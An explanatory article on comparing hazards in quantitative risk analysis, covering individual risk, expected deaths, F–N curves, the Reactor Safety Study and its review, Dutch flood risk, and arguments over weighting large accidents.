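# Individual risk and societal catastrophe risk in comparisons of hazards

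## Individual risk, expected deaths and societal risk

Quantitative risk analysis estimates how often a hazard, such as a chemical plant, a river dike or an airport, will kill people, and how many it will kill. Engineers and safety regulators use these estimates to license installations, decide where houses may stand and compare one danger with another. The simplest comparison lists the yearly chance of death from different causes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, published such a list in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carry a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100. The risk is about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning.

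HSE observed that people treat lightning as negligible because the risk to each person is very low and because lightning generally kills only one person at a time. The list shows only the risk to each person, so another hazard could have the same entry, 1 in 10 million, and kill a whole city when it struck. HSE did caution that an identical risk from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone, since people dislike some dangers more than others and have more choice about some than others. These differences are in how people regard a risk, but the number who die together is a fact about the hazard itself, and a list of yearly risks omits it. The question is therefore what a comparison of yearly death risks leaves out and when the omission matters.

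*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 ways to quantify risk. Most of the argument here uses only individual risk, expected deaths and societal risk.

### Whose risk a figure describes

Individual risk is the probability per year that a given hazard kills one person, actual or hypothetical. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, calculates it by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident by the probability that such an accident would kill the person. If a storage tank explodes on average once in 1,000 years, and an explosion would kill a certain neighbour with probability 1 in 10, that neighbour's individual risk is 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody's individual risk from the tank exploding can exceed the yearly probability that it explodes.

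The "one person" in the definition can be an actual person, with their own job and habits, or a hypothetical person used to describe the risk at a place. *Risk Metrics*, a glossary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines localized individual risk as the chance that an accident kills an average, unprotected person who stays at one spot all year. Planners map this risk as contours around a plant, and it can be calculated even for an empty field. A resident who spends half the time elsewhere runs roughly half the mapped risk, if accidents are equally likely at any hour.

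Individual risk can also be an average over a population, calculated by dividing a year's deaths by the number of people exposed to the hazard. The figures in HSE's list are averages, and HSE warned that a person's own risk may be well above or below them. Age alone can make a large difference. By HSE's figures, a British man of 20 had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause, while a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance.

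### From one person to a population

A hazard's expected deaths are the average number of deaths it causes per year. When n people all have the same individual risk, expected deaths are n times that risk; when their risks differ, expected deaths are the sum of those risks. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, expected deaths are 0.01 a year. With 10 million, they are 100 a year, and the public may well be indignant, though each driver's risk is the same. Lewis (2007), a consultant, noted in *Risk Criteria* that limits on individual risk are largely independent of how many people a hazard threatens, and considered this an advantage because the same limit then suits many different activities.

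The addition works whether or not the deaths have anything to do with one another. Give each person i a variable Xᵢ that equals 1 if the hazard kills that person this year and 0 if it does not. The average value of Xᵢ is pᵢ, the person's individual risk. The year's death toll is the sum of all the Xᵢ, and the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages:

E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

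The expected number of deaths does not depend on whether the deaths are independent. If two people each have a 1 in 10 annual risk of dying and can only die together, there are two deaths in one year out of ten, an average of 0.2 a year. If they can never die in the same year, there is one death in two years out of ten, and the average is still 0.2.

### One town, two hazards

In a town of 10,000 people, each with an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, expected deaths are 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 a year.

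Suppose first that the danger comes from faulty heaters, one in each bedroom, which fail independently and kill only the sleeper. The number of deaths per year then follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. In about 37% of years nobody dies, in another 37% one person does, in 18% two do, and in 8% three or more do. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll typically is from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or almost exactly 1. Ten or more people would die in about one year in nine million.

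Suppose instead that the heaters are safe, but a depot at the edge of town holds enough explosive to kill everyone and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of blowing up in any year. Each resident's annual risk is still 1 in 10,000, and expected deaths are still 1 a year, but in any given year either nobody dies or all 10,000 residents do. The standard deviation of annual deaths is 10,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 100.

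For a resident who cares only about personal survival, the heaters and the depot are equally bad, because each has about a 0.8% chance of killing them over eighty years in the town. Individual risk is the right measure for that resident, but it doesn't show how the risks to the town differ. Over a century, if newcomers replace the dead, the heaters kill about 100 people, give or take 10, and the town survives. The depot has a 99% chance of killing nobody in that time and a 1% chance of ending the town. A century's accident statistics would therefore very probably show regular deaths from the heaters and make the depot look harmless.

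### How correlation enters

The heaters and the depot are the two ends of a scale, and the position on it is the correlation between deaths, which statisticians write ρ (the Greek letter rho). Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, studied sums of yes-or-no events that are not independent, with loan defaults as one application: a bank cares a good deal whether its borrowers fail one by one or all in the same crisis. For N people who each have risk p, and among whom every pair has correlation ρ, their formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes to

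Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

The factor in front of the bracket is the variance in the number of deaths if the N people die independently. The term (N−1)ρ accounts for people's tendency to die in the same year as one another.

ρ measures how much learning of one death should change the estimated chance of someone else's. If a resident learns that the hazard has killed one neighbour this year, the chance that it has also killed a second becomes p + ρ(1−p), which is a fraction ρ of the way from p to 1. For the heaters, ρ is 0 and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000, while for the depot, ρ is 1 and the second death is certain. Setting ρ = 1 turns the bracket into N, and the formula gives the depot's standard deviation of 100.

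Even a small positive correlation can greatly increase the variance, because it is multiplied by N−1. If ρ is 0.01, learning that one person has died raises another person's chance of dying only to about 1 in 100, but the standard deviation is 10, ten times what it would be under independence. A town of 100 blocks, each with 100 people and one small depot, would have about that much correlation on average. Negative correlation can only be very slight in a town this size. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* contains a short proof, in its 2014 appendix, that N equally correlated variables cannot have a ρ below −1/(N−1), which is about −0.0001 for the town. At that limit the variance is zero and exactly one resident dies every year, as if chosen by lot.

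| What kills people in the town | Correlation ρ | Expected deaths per year | Standard deviation | Years without a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly lottery with one victim | −0.0001 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Independent heater failures | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 small depots, one per block | 0.01 (average) | 1 | 10 | 99% |
| One large depot | 1 | 1 | 100 | 99.99% |

Every resident in every row has the same individual risk.

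Hazards with the same average and standard deviation of yearly deaths can still differ in the size of their accidents. Suppose the large depot's yearly chance of an accident is only 1 in a million, and faulty heaters account for the rest of each resident's 1 in 10,000 risk. Expected deaths are again 1 and the standard deviation is again about 10, as with the 100 small depots. But the small depots kill 100 people about once a century, while this combination has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 10,000.

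Analysts therefore need the whole relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each kills. This relation is called societal risk, or group risk (*groepsrisico*) in Dutch law. Analysts usually display it as an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Some authors, including Lewis, also count expected deaths as a measure of societal risk, but the two are better kept separate because, as Lewis noted, expected deaths don't show how an accident's frequency relates to its size. The fatal accident rate, a common industry measure of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, has the same limitation because, as NTNU points out, it does not distinguish accidents with one death from accidents with several.

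Scale aversion is the view that one accident with many deaths should count for more than the same number of single deaths. Whether to accept it is a question of values that calculating the variance cannot settle, so the arithmetic does not prove that the depot is worse than the heaters. It shows only that someone who holds this view, or wants to argue against it, cannot work from individual risks alone.

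### Why a limit on individual risk does not prevent disasters

Dutch policy on hazardous plants limits the individual risk at a new house to 1 in a million per year. In 2010 Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explained in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* why such a limit cannot by itself keep accidents with many deaths from happening too often. The main reason is that the area a single accident devastates has a different shape from the area where the yearly risk exceeds the limit, and can stretch far beyond it.

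A hypothetical plant releases a cloud of poisonous gas once in 100,000 years, on average. The wind carries the cloud over one of 20 equally likely districts, where it kills all 1,000 inhabitants. Each inhabitant's annual risk is 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 20, or 1 in 2 million, which is half the Dutch limit, so every house is in a permitted place. If builders double the number of houses, each person's risk stays the same, but the next release kills 2,000 people. Even though no one's risk exceeds the limit, a country with 1,000 such plants should expect a disaster of this kind about once a century.

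Dutch flood estimates have the same pattern. In a preliminary estimate, Jonkman and colleagues put the chance of a flood in South Holland, a densely populated area behind a single ring of dikes, at 1 in 10,000 per year, with 1,566 expected deaths if it happened. A longer paper on the same research, *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, draws on a separate, more detailed study, in which individual risk exceeds 1 in a million per year in only about 1.9% of the flooded area. Individual risk is low because floods are rare there, most people caught in one survive, and different floods cover different ground. For example, if a flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and kills 1% of the people it reaches, each of them has an individual risk of 1 in a million per year. An official who checked only individual risk would pass nearly the whole area and miss the possibility of a single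 flood killing more than a thousand people.

The geometry shows that a limit on individual risk does not cap the frequency of disasters, but it does not show that a country should want such a cap. The Dutch engineers based that argument on public reaction. They wrote that a vast number of small accidents can pass largely unnoticed, while one with many deaths can shock a nation.

### Why a societal measure also misleads

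The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the same town has 2,500 households of four, and an accident destroys one house and kills the family in it once every 100 years on average. Expected deaths are 0.04 a year, a twenty-fifth of those from the heaters or the depot, so a ranking by expected deaths would put this hazard far down the list. The F–N curve has a single step, at four deaths and a frequency of 1 in 100 a year.

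Both descriptions fit two different situations. If the accident is equally likely to strike any house, each resident has an individual risk of 1 in 250,000 per year. If it can strike only the house beside the pressure vessel, the four people in that house each have a risk of 1 in 100 per year, the same as HSE's weekend rock climber, and the other 9,996 residents have none. Over ten years, the family has nearly a 10% chance of being killed. Expected deaths and the F–N curve are identical in the two cases because they count deaths without regard to who dies. The average individual risk is also 1 in 250,000 in both cases, because it divides the family's risk among the whole town.

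The distribution of the risk has been lost, and TU Delft treats that as a matter of distributive justice. In its view, a limit on individual risk exists to stop some people from carrying a disproportionate share. HSE's example was a dam, which endangers the people who live near it while people further away share the benefits. British inspectors therefore consider both the societal risk and how the risk is distributed. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major chemical accidents could happen, good practice is enough only if the site's societal risk is broadly acceptable and no individual or group bears a relatively high risk that the operator could still reduce at a cost not grossly out of proportion to the gain.

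## How an F–N curve is built and read

An F–N curve starts from a list of possible accidents, with estimates of how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. The list below is for an invented chemical plant beside a town, with the deadliest accident first.

| Accident | Deaths, N | Frequency per year, f | Frequency of N or more deaths, F(N) | f × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas cloud reaches the town at night | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0020 |
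| Gas cloud reaches the town by day | 50 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | 0.0020 |
| Storage tank explodes | 10 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |
| Road tanker catches fire | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |
| Pipe bursts | 1 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0040 |
| Total | | 0.005 | | 0.0119 |

The fourth column is a running total of the frequencies, from the top down. Only the night-time gas cloud kills 200 people, so F(200) is its frequency, 0.00001 a year. Both gas clouds kill at least 50, so F(50) is the sum of their frequencies, 0.00005 a year. The bottom entry, F(1), is the frequency of any fatal accident at the plant, which is once in 200 years on average. For a number of deaths that is not listed, F has the same value as at the next larger number listed. For example, F(20) equals F(50) because every accident here that kills at least 20 people kills at least 50.

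On a graph, these values form a staircase that descends to the right. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (Duijm, 2009), a report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, explains such a staircase from its right-hand end, where the lowest step represents the worst accident and each step further left adds another scenario. A long flat stretch means that the list has no accidents of those sizes. F(10) is the frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths, though it is easily misread as the frequency of accidents with exactly ten. For this plant, the frequency of accidents with exactly ten deaths is 0.00015, while F(10) is 0.0002 because it also includes the gas clouds.

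Both axes are usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and the distance from 1 to 10 deaths is the same as from 100 to 1,000. On a linear scale the gas clouds would barely be visible, because F(50) is a hundredth of F(1). Logarithmic scales also make the effects of safety measures simple to see, since halving the frequency of every accident lowers the whole curve by a fixed distance, and halving the deaths in every accident moves it a fixed distance to the left.

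### Expected deaths and the area under the curve

Adding up F(N) for every value of N gives the expected deaths per year:

F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … = expected deaths per year

The reason is that an accident with ten deaths counts once in F(1), once in F(2) and so on up to F(10), which makes ten times in all. The sum therefore multiplies each accident's frequency by its deaths. For the plant, F(N) has one value at N = 1, another for N = 2 and 3, and others for N = 4 to 10, 11 to 50 and 51 to 200, so the sum is

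1 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.001 + 7 × 0.0002 + 40 × 0.00005 + 150 × 0.00001 = 0.0119

This matches the total in the last column of the table, and amounts to one death every 84 years on average.

On ordinary axes, the area under the staircase equals the sum, which is the expected number of deaths, but on logarithmic axes the visible area is no guide to it. The term for N = 1, which counts the first victim of every accident, makes up 42% of the plant's expected deaths, yet it has no width on a logarithmic axis that begins at 1. Two curves that look similar can therefore have quite different expected deaths, so an analyst has to calculate the sum.

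In the town with the heaters and the depot, each hazard causes an average of one death a year, but their F–N curves look very different. The heaters' curve is a single point at one death and a frequency of once a year. The depot's curve is a flat line at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, from 1 death to 10,000.

F is a frequency, the average number of accidents per year, so unlike a probability it can be greater than 1. If accidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−F). For the chemical plant, the frequency and the probability are almost the same, 0.005 and 0.00499. For the heaters, F(1) is 1 and the probability is 63%, which agrees with the 37% of years in which nobody dies. Many authors call F a probability, which does no harm for rare disasters. The curve counts deaths per accident, not per year, so a year in which two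 heaters each kill one sleeper adds two accidents with one death and none with two.

### Curves from records and curves from models

Where accidents are common enough, analysts can build the curve from records. For each N, they count the accidents that killed at least N people and divide by the number of years covered. This requires no theory of how accidents happen, but the curve stops at the largest accident on record, and the absence of larger accidents is weak evidence about how often they occur. If 50 years pass without an accident of a certain size, the true frequency could still be as high as 3 per 50 years, because at that rate the probability of 50 years without one is about 5%.

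For rarer accidents, analysts need a model to estimate the frequencies of events that nobody has seen. The resulting curve can extend to frequencies of once in a million years or lower, but its accuracy there depends on which scenarios the model includes and on the assumptions behind each frequency. A modelled curve looks just like one drawn from records, and the most famous early F–N diagram showed both kinds side by side.

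### Farmer's line and the Reactor Safety Study

The diagram entered safety analysis through nuclear power. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British reactor-safety specialist, proposed a limit on how often a reactor might release radioactivity, which was stricter for larger releases. Farmer measured the size of an accident not by deaths but by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public from a reactor that met this limit. An engineer who commented on *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission blog post, remembered receiving Farmer's paper in 1968 with instructions to optimise a reactor design by it, and finding this impossible without first assessing the risk of the whole plant.

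The US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for an assessment of that kind by March 1972, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The work took three years, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted a core, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the frequency of accidents from the frequencies of the individual failures that could lead to them. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the broken valves, pumps and human errors that could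 cause it. The team combined the resulting releases with weather and population data in 140,000 different ways.

The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to kill nobody soon afterwards. The worst case it reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. It then plotted the risk from the 100 reactors it expected to be running by 1980 alongside the risks from dam failures, air crashes, meteorites and other dangers in the United States.

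| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Toxic gas release | once in 100 years | once in 1,000 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 100 nuclear reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |

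The executive summary concluded from these curves that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. But no single ratio can describe the gap between two curves of different shape. By the team's own figures, air crashes were 50,000 times more likely than reactors to kill 100 people, but only 500 times more likely to kill 1,000. For toxic gas, the ratio was 1,000 at both death tolls.

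Car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year but were missing from the graph for lack of data. They appeared in a separate list of individual risks, at 1 in 4,000 per year, compared with 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents.

More seriously, the graph counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The team left out later cancers because it had no comparable figures for dams or chemical plants. This made the comparison consistent but favoured reactors, because delayed cancer is a large part of the harm from radiation. In the text, the team estimated that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. At that rate, there would be 3,400 in twenty years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the frequency the graph shows for 1,000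 or more deaths.

### The Lewis review

After members of Congress expressed misgivings, the NRC asked seven experts in 1977 to review the work. Their chairman was Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California (not the consultant Lewis who wrote *Risk Criteria*). In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the margins of error were far too narrow. Rasmussen's team had given a factor of 5 either way for the reactor probabilities and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths.

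One of their reasons was common-cause failure. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is 1 in a million. But if one fire can disable all three systems, the disaster is about as likely as the fire. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done much of this, disabling safety systems meant to back each other up. Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. They added that no list of accident sequences can be complete in a mathematical sense, so an analyst can only try to show that the missing sequences contribute little to the risk.

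Lewis and colleagues also objected to the Rasmussen team's analysis of Browns Ferry. The last four pressure-relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The team treated the time of failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

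The reviewers nevertheless called the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give much confidence in a melt probability well below the limit set by experience. That limit was loose because, by the same arithmetic as for the 50-year record, 200 reactor-years without a melt are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 200 per reactor per year, 300 times the team's estimate. Most of the gap between the limit set by experience and the frequencies on the graph therefore came from the model.

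The reviewers criticized the executive summary most sharply, the part that politicians and the public read. They found that it understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities, and that people had misused it in arguments over reactor safety. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress this statement and new instructions that barred staff from using the comparison curves without indicating how uncertain they were.

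The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had carried out its own reviews. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the figures could not be too optimistic by as much as a factor of 4, and were probably quite pessimistic. Even if EPRI was right about the early deaths, that would not resolve the complaint that the graph omitted later ones. Probabilistic risk assessment survived the dispute and now has a major role in how the NRC regulates reactors.

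### Floods, chemical plants and traffic in the Netherlands

The F–N curve for flooding in South Holland, where individual risk from flooding is low almost everywhere, is very different from the curve for American reactors. In *Flood Risk Assessment in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Kok and Vrijling (2008) modelled the dikes and dunes around the area's 3.6 million inhabitants and identified 427 possible combinations of breaches, with a combined probability of about 1 in 2,500 per year. They then simulated the ten most likely floods, which account for 99% of that probability, and estimated how many people each would kill.

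Evacuation would help little, because a storm surge on the coast leaves 10 to 20 hours between the final forecast and the breach, while emptying the threatened area would often take more than 24 hours and sometimes more than 50. The engineers expected at most a fifth of the people to get out in time. Their estimates range from about 100 deaths for a single breach on the seafront at The Hague to about 5,000 for breaches at three places along the coast.

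Only two of the ten floods would kill more than 3,000 people, and they determine the right-hand end of the curve. One, with breaches at The Hague and nearby Ter Heijde, has a probability of 7.2 in a million per year. The other, with a further breach at Katwijk, has a probability of 2.2 in a million per year. F(3,000) is their sum, 9.4 in a million per year, or about once in 106,000 years. The area under the whole curve is the expected number of deaths per year, 0.21. More than half of it comes from one breach, at Kralingen in Rotterdam, which would kill about 1,000 people and is much more likely than either coastal flood.

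Divided among all the inhabitants, 0.21 deaths a year is an average individual risk of about 1 in 17 million. The risk is uneven, reaching about 1 in 10,000 north-east of Rotterdam for someone who is always there and never evacuates. However, when Jonkman and colleagues compared flooding with external safety on an F–N diagram, the flood curve for South Holland alone lay above the external-safety curve for the entire country for accidents with more than 100 deaths. External safety is the Dutch term for the danger to the public from airports and from storing and transporting hazardous substances.

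Traffic has almost the opposite profile to flooding. Jonkman (2007), in *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment*, plotted Dutch road accidents for 2003, when 940 people died but no accident killed more than five. With a population of about 16 million, the average individual risk was 1 in 17,000, a thousand times the flood risk in South Holland. The traffic curve starts at a frequency of hundreds of fatal accidents a year and ends at a handful of deaths per accident, while the flood curve starts at a frequency of 1 in 2,500 a year and extends to thousands of deaths.

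The traffic curve covers a single year, so it would most likely not include a coach crash that kills 20 people once a decade. Even so, no plausible road accident would kill nearly as many people as a major flood.

### What the curve leaves out

The height of an F–N curve depends on how much the analyst includes. The curve for 100 American reactors is a hundred times as high as the curve for one, though no reactor is any more dangerous. The Dutch comparison set one flood-prone area against a national total, so a national flood curve would be higher still. Analysts can calculate that curve by adding the frequencies for separate areas, provided that the areas flood independently. If one storm can flood two areas, adding the frequencies counts one large disaster as two medium ones. Analysts also differ on whom they count as possible victims. Duijm noted that some include a plant's own workers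 and the employees of neighbouring firms, while others count only the general population.

Uncertainty is greatest at the right-hand end, where the deadliest accidents are. Jonkman and colleagues did not simulate the 417 less likely floods, some with four or five simultaneous breaches, and acknowledged that a few could be worse than anything on their curve. The worst flood they simulated had three breaches, whereas the Dutch flood of 1953 had about 140 and the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 about 25. The 417 floods have a combined probability of roughly 5 in a million per year. If all of them were as deadly as the worst one simulated, expected deaths would rise by only about a tenth, but disasters that deadly would be about three times as frequent. Leaving out rare scenarios can therefore have little effect on the average but still distort the part of the curve used to judge catastrophes.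 Earlier researchers, who assumed that almost the whole area would flood, estimated far higher death tolls. Jonkman cites one estimate of 70,000 and another with an upper limit of 139,500.

An F–N curve does not show who dies, so it cannot show that most of those who died after Hurricane Katrina were elderly. It also leaves out harm to survivors. The worst simulated flood would expose a million people to the water and cause €37 billion of damage. Analysts can draw a similar curve for financial damage, but neither curve would show the effect on New Orleans as a city, which had only about half of its population back almost two years after the flood.

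## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

An F–N curve shows how often accidents of each size happen, but not whether one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Analysts who have to rank two hazards usually answer that question by giving an accident with n deaths a weight of n^α. If α (alpha) is 1, each death counts the same, however many other people die with it. If α is above 1, the weight grows faster than the death toll. This is called scale aversion, though economists often call it catastrophe aversion. If α is below 1, 100 people who die together count for less than 100 who die separately.

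To score a whole hazard, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of each accident by its weight and adds up the results. The total is the risk integral:

Risk integral = f(1) × 1^α + f(2) × 2^α + f(3) × 3^α + …

Here f(n) is the frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths. When α is 1, the risk integral is the expected number of deaths per year. Other values of α can greatly change the comparison.

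| α | Weight of one accident with 100 deaths | Weight of 100 accidents with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 251 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

The last column never changes, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

At the invented chemical plant, a burst pipe kills one person about once in 250 years, and a night-time gas cloud kills 200 people about once in 100,000 years. With α at 1, the pipe accounts for 34% of the plant's risk integral and the cloud for 17%. With α at 1.2, the pipe's share falls to 21% and the cloud's rises to 30%. With α at 2, the pipe's share is below 1% and the cloud's is 76%. An operator who could eliminate only one of these dangers would choose the pipe with α at 1 and the cloud with α at 1.2 or 2. A high α also makes the risk integral depend mostly on the frequency of the rarest accident, which is usually the least reliable number in the analysis.

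### Scale aversion, risk aversion and dread

In expected-utility theory, people are risk-averse about something if they prefer a fixed amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Someone who is risk-averse about deaths would rather have 100 people die for certain than take an even chance of 200 deaths or none. Scale aversion concerns how deaths are grouped into accidents, and it can matter when nothing is uncertain. If 100 people will certainly die next year, either in one explosion or in 100 separate falls, risk aversion gives no reason to prefer either, but a scale-averse person prefers the falls. Risk aversion can also matter where scale aversion does not. A risk-averse person prefers one certain accident with 100 deaths to an even chance of two such accidents or none, but the two options have the same risk integral for any value of α because all the accidents are the same size.

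A dislike of large accidents is hard to tell apart from a dislike of gambling with lives when only one accident can happen, because the total death toll is then the size of that accident. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, an economists' review of the research on this question, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of total deaths with the same average. This definition covers both attitudes, and several of the experiments they review measure mainly the dislike of gambling.

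The probabilities of accidents are also uncertain. Tim Bedford, a risk analyst, argued in 2013 that when accidents are rare, the observed frequencies of accidents of different sizes are a poor substitute for their probabilities. Rheinberger and Treich report that he proposed a weighting with two parameters, instead of the single exponent α, to allow for this uncertainty. An analyst who uses only α may raise it because they distrust the estimates, and the result will look like a judgement about how bad large accidents are.

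Dread is the fear of a particular way of dying. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a set of studies for HSE, tried to measure it separately from the size of the risk. In late 2003, 78 people, in small groups in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London, chose which of two causes of death should become more likely, by 10 or 30 in 50 million. They answered first knowing only how likely each cause already was, then again with the causes named, so any change in their answers showed how they felt about the cause itself. Participants dreaded train accidents, fires in public places, murder and drowning. Murder and drowning generally kill one person at a time, so people can dread a death that has nothing to do with a large accident.

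Dread also had less effect on the value of safety than might be expected. Chilton and colleagues found that people dreaded some causes of death but also knew them to be very unlikely, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. British transport planners use a figure called the value of preventing a fatality. If 100,000 people would pay an average of £20 each to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is £2 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. Chilton and colleagues recommended using the value for road deaths, then £1.38 million, for all the causes they studied.

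### The case for extra weight and its cost in lives

A hundred deaths in one village do more damage than a hundred deaths spread across a country. The survivors may lose their relatives, their neighbours and their employer on the same day. Ambulance crews and burns units that could treat every casualty of a hundred small fires could not treat the same number of people in one evening. After a disaster, people may stop trusting the regulator or avoid a whole industry. Rheinberger and Treich add that a very large event can disable the courts and insurers that would normally compensate the victims. Even a much smaller accident can bankrupt the firm responsible, and a firm that cannot pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it.

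The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave an extreme version of the argument in 2007. He imagined three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would give priority to the third, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people.

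These are good reasons to count the wider harm of a disaster, but weaker reasons to raise the death toll to a power. A careful estimate of n already includes people who die because hospitals are overwhelmed, so adding weight for overwhelmed hospitals counts those deaths twice. Analysts can often estimate other harms, such as lost homes, jobs and trust, and add them separately. The weight n^α can stand in for these harms only if they grow predictably with the number of deaths, and often they don't. For example, a flood can destroy a town even if everyone leaves in time and nobody dies. The exponent is easier to defend for events so large that nobody could list the further consequences, though the right exponent is then hard to determine.

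The main argument against scale aversion is that every victim's loss is the same, regardless of how many others die. If budgets are limited, giving disasters extra weight also means more people die elsewhere. With α at 1.2, a regulator would rather prevent one accident with 100 deaths than prevent 250 separate deaths, and would let 150 more people die. With α at 2, the regulator would rather prevent the one accident than 9,999 separate deaths.

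In 1994 British Rail, the state railway, adopted two values of preventing a fatality, according to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013). It used the road value of £715,330 where passengers or workers had a good deal of control, as in single deaths on platforms. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where an accident could affect many people who had little control, or where the existing risk was high. The railway would therefore pay as much to prevent 10 expected deaths in train crashes as to prevent 28 on platforms. Experienced decision makers had supplied the multipliers by judgement, based on six factors. The potential for catastrophe was only one of these, so the higher value did not reflect the size of accidents alone.

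Public authorities have not answered this question consistently, even within one country. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, noted that Dutch limits for hazardous industry are disproportionately stricter for accidents that kill many people, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally.

People are sometimes better off running a risk together. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which. If each takes a different aircraft, one will die and three will mourn. If they all take the same one, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die and a 3 in 4 chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in either case. With α at 2, the risk integral is 1 if they split up and 16/4 = 4 if they fly together, so a scale-averse regulator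 would separate them. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together, because this nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

The American President and Vice President, on the other hand, travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. The Vice President's main duty is to take over if the President dies, so the country loses much more if they die together than if they die at different times. The family loses most when some members die and others survive. A death toll cannot distinguish these cases because it does not include the victims' relationships to each other or to everyone else.

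### The conflict with spreading risk fairly

Many people want risks to be shared evenly as well as kept low. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for even sharing conflicts with the wish to avoid catastrophes. Anyone who always prefers a more equal distribution of risk, other things being equal, and judges outcomes by the number of deaths must prefer a small chance of many deaths to the certainty of a few, when the expected number of deaths is the same.

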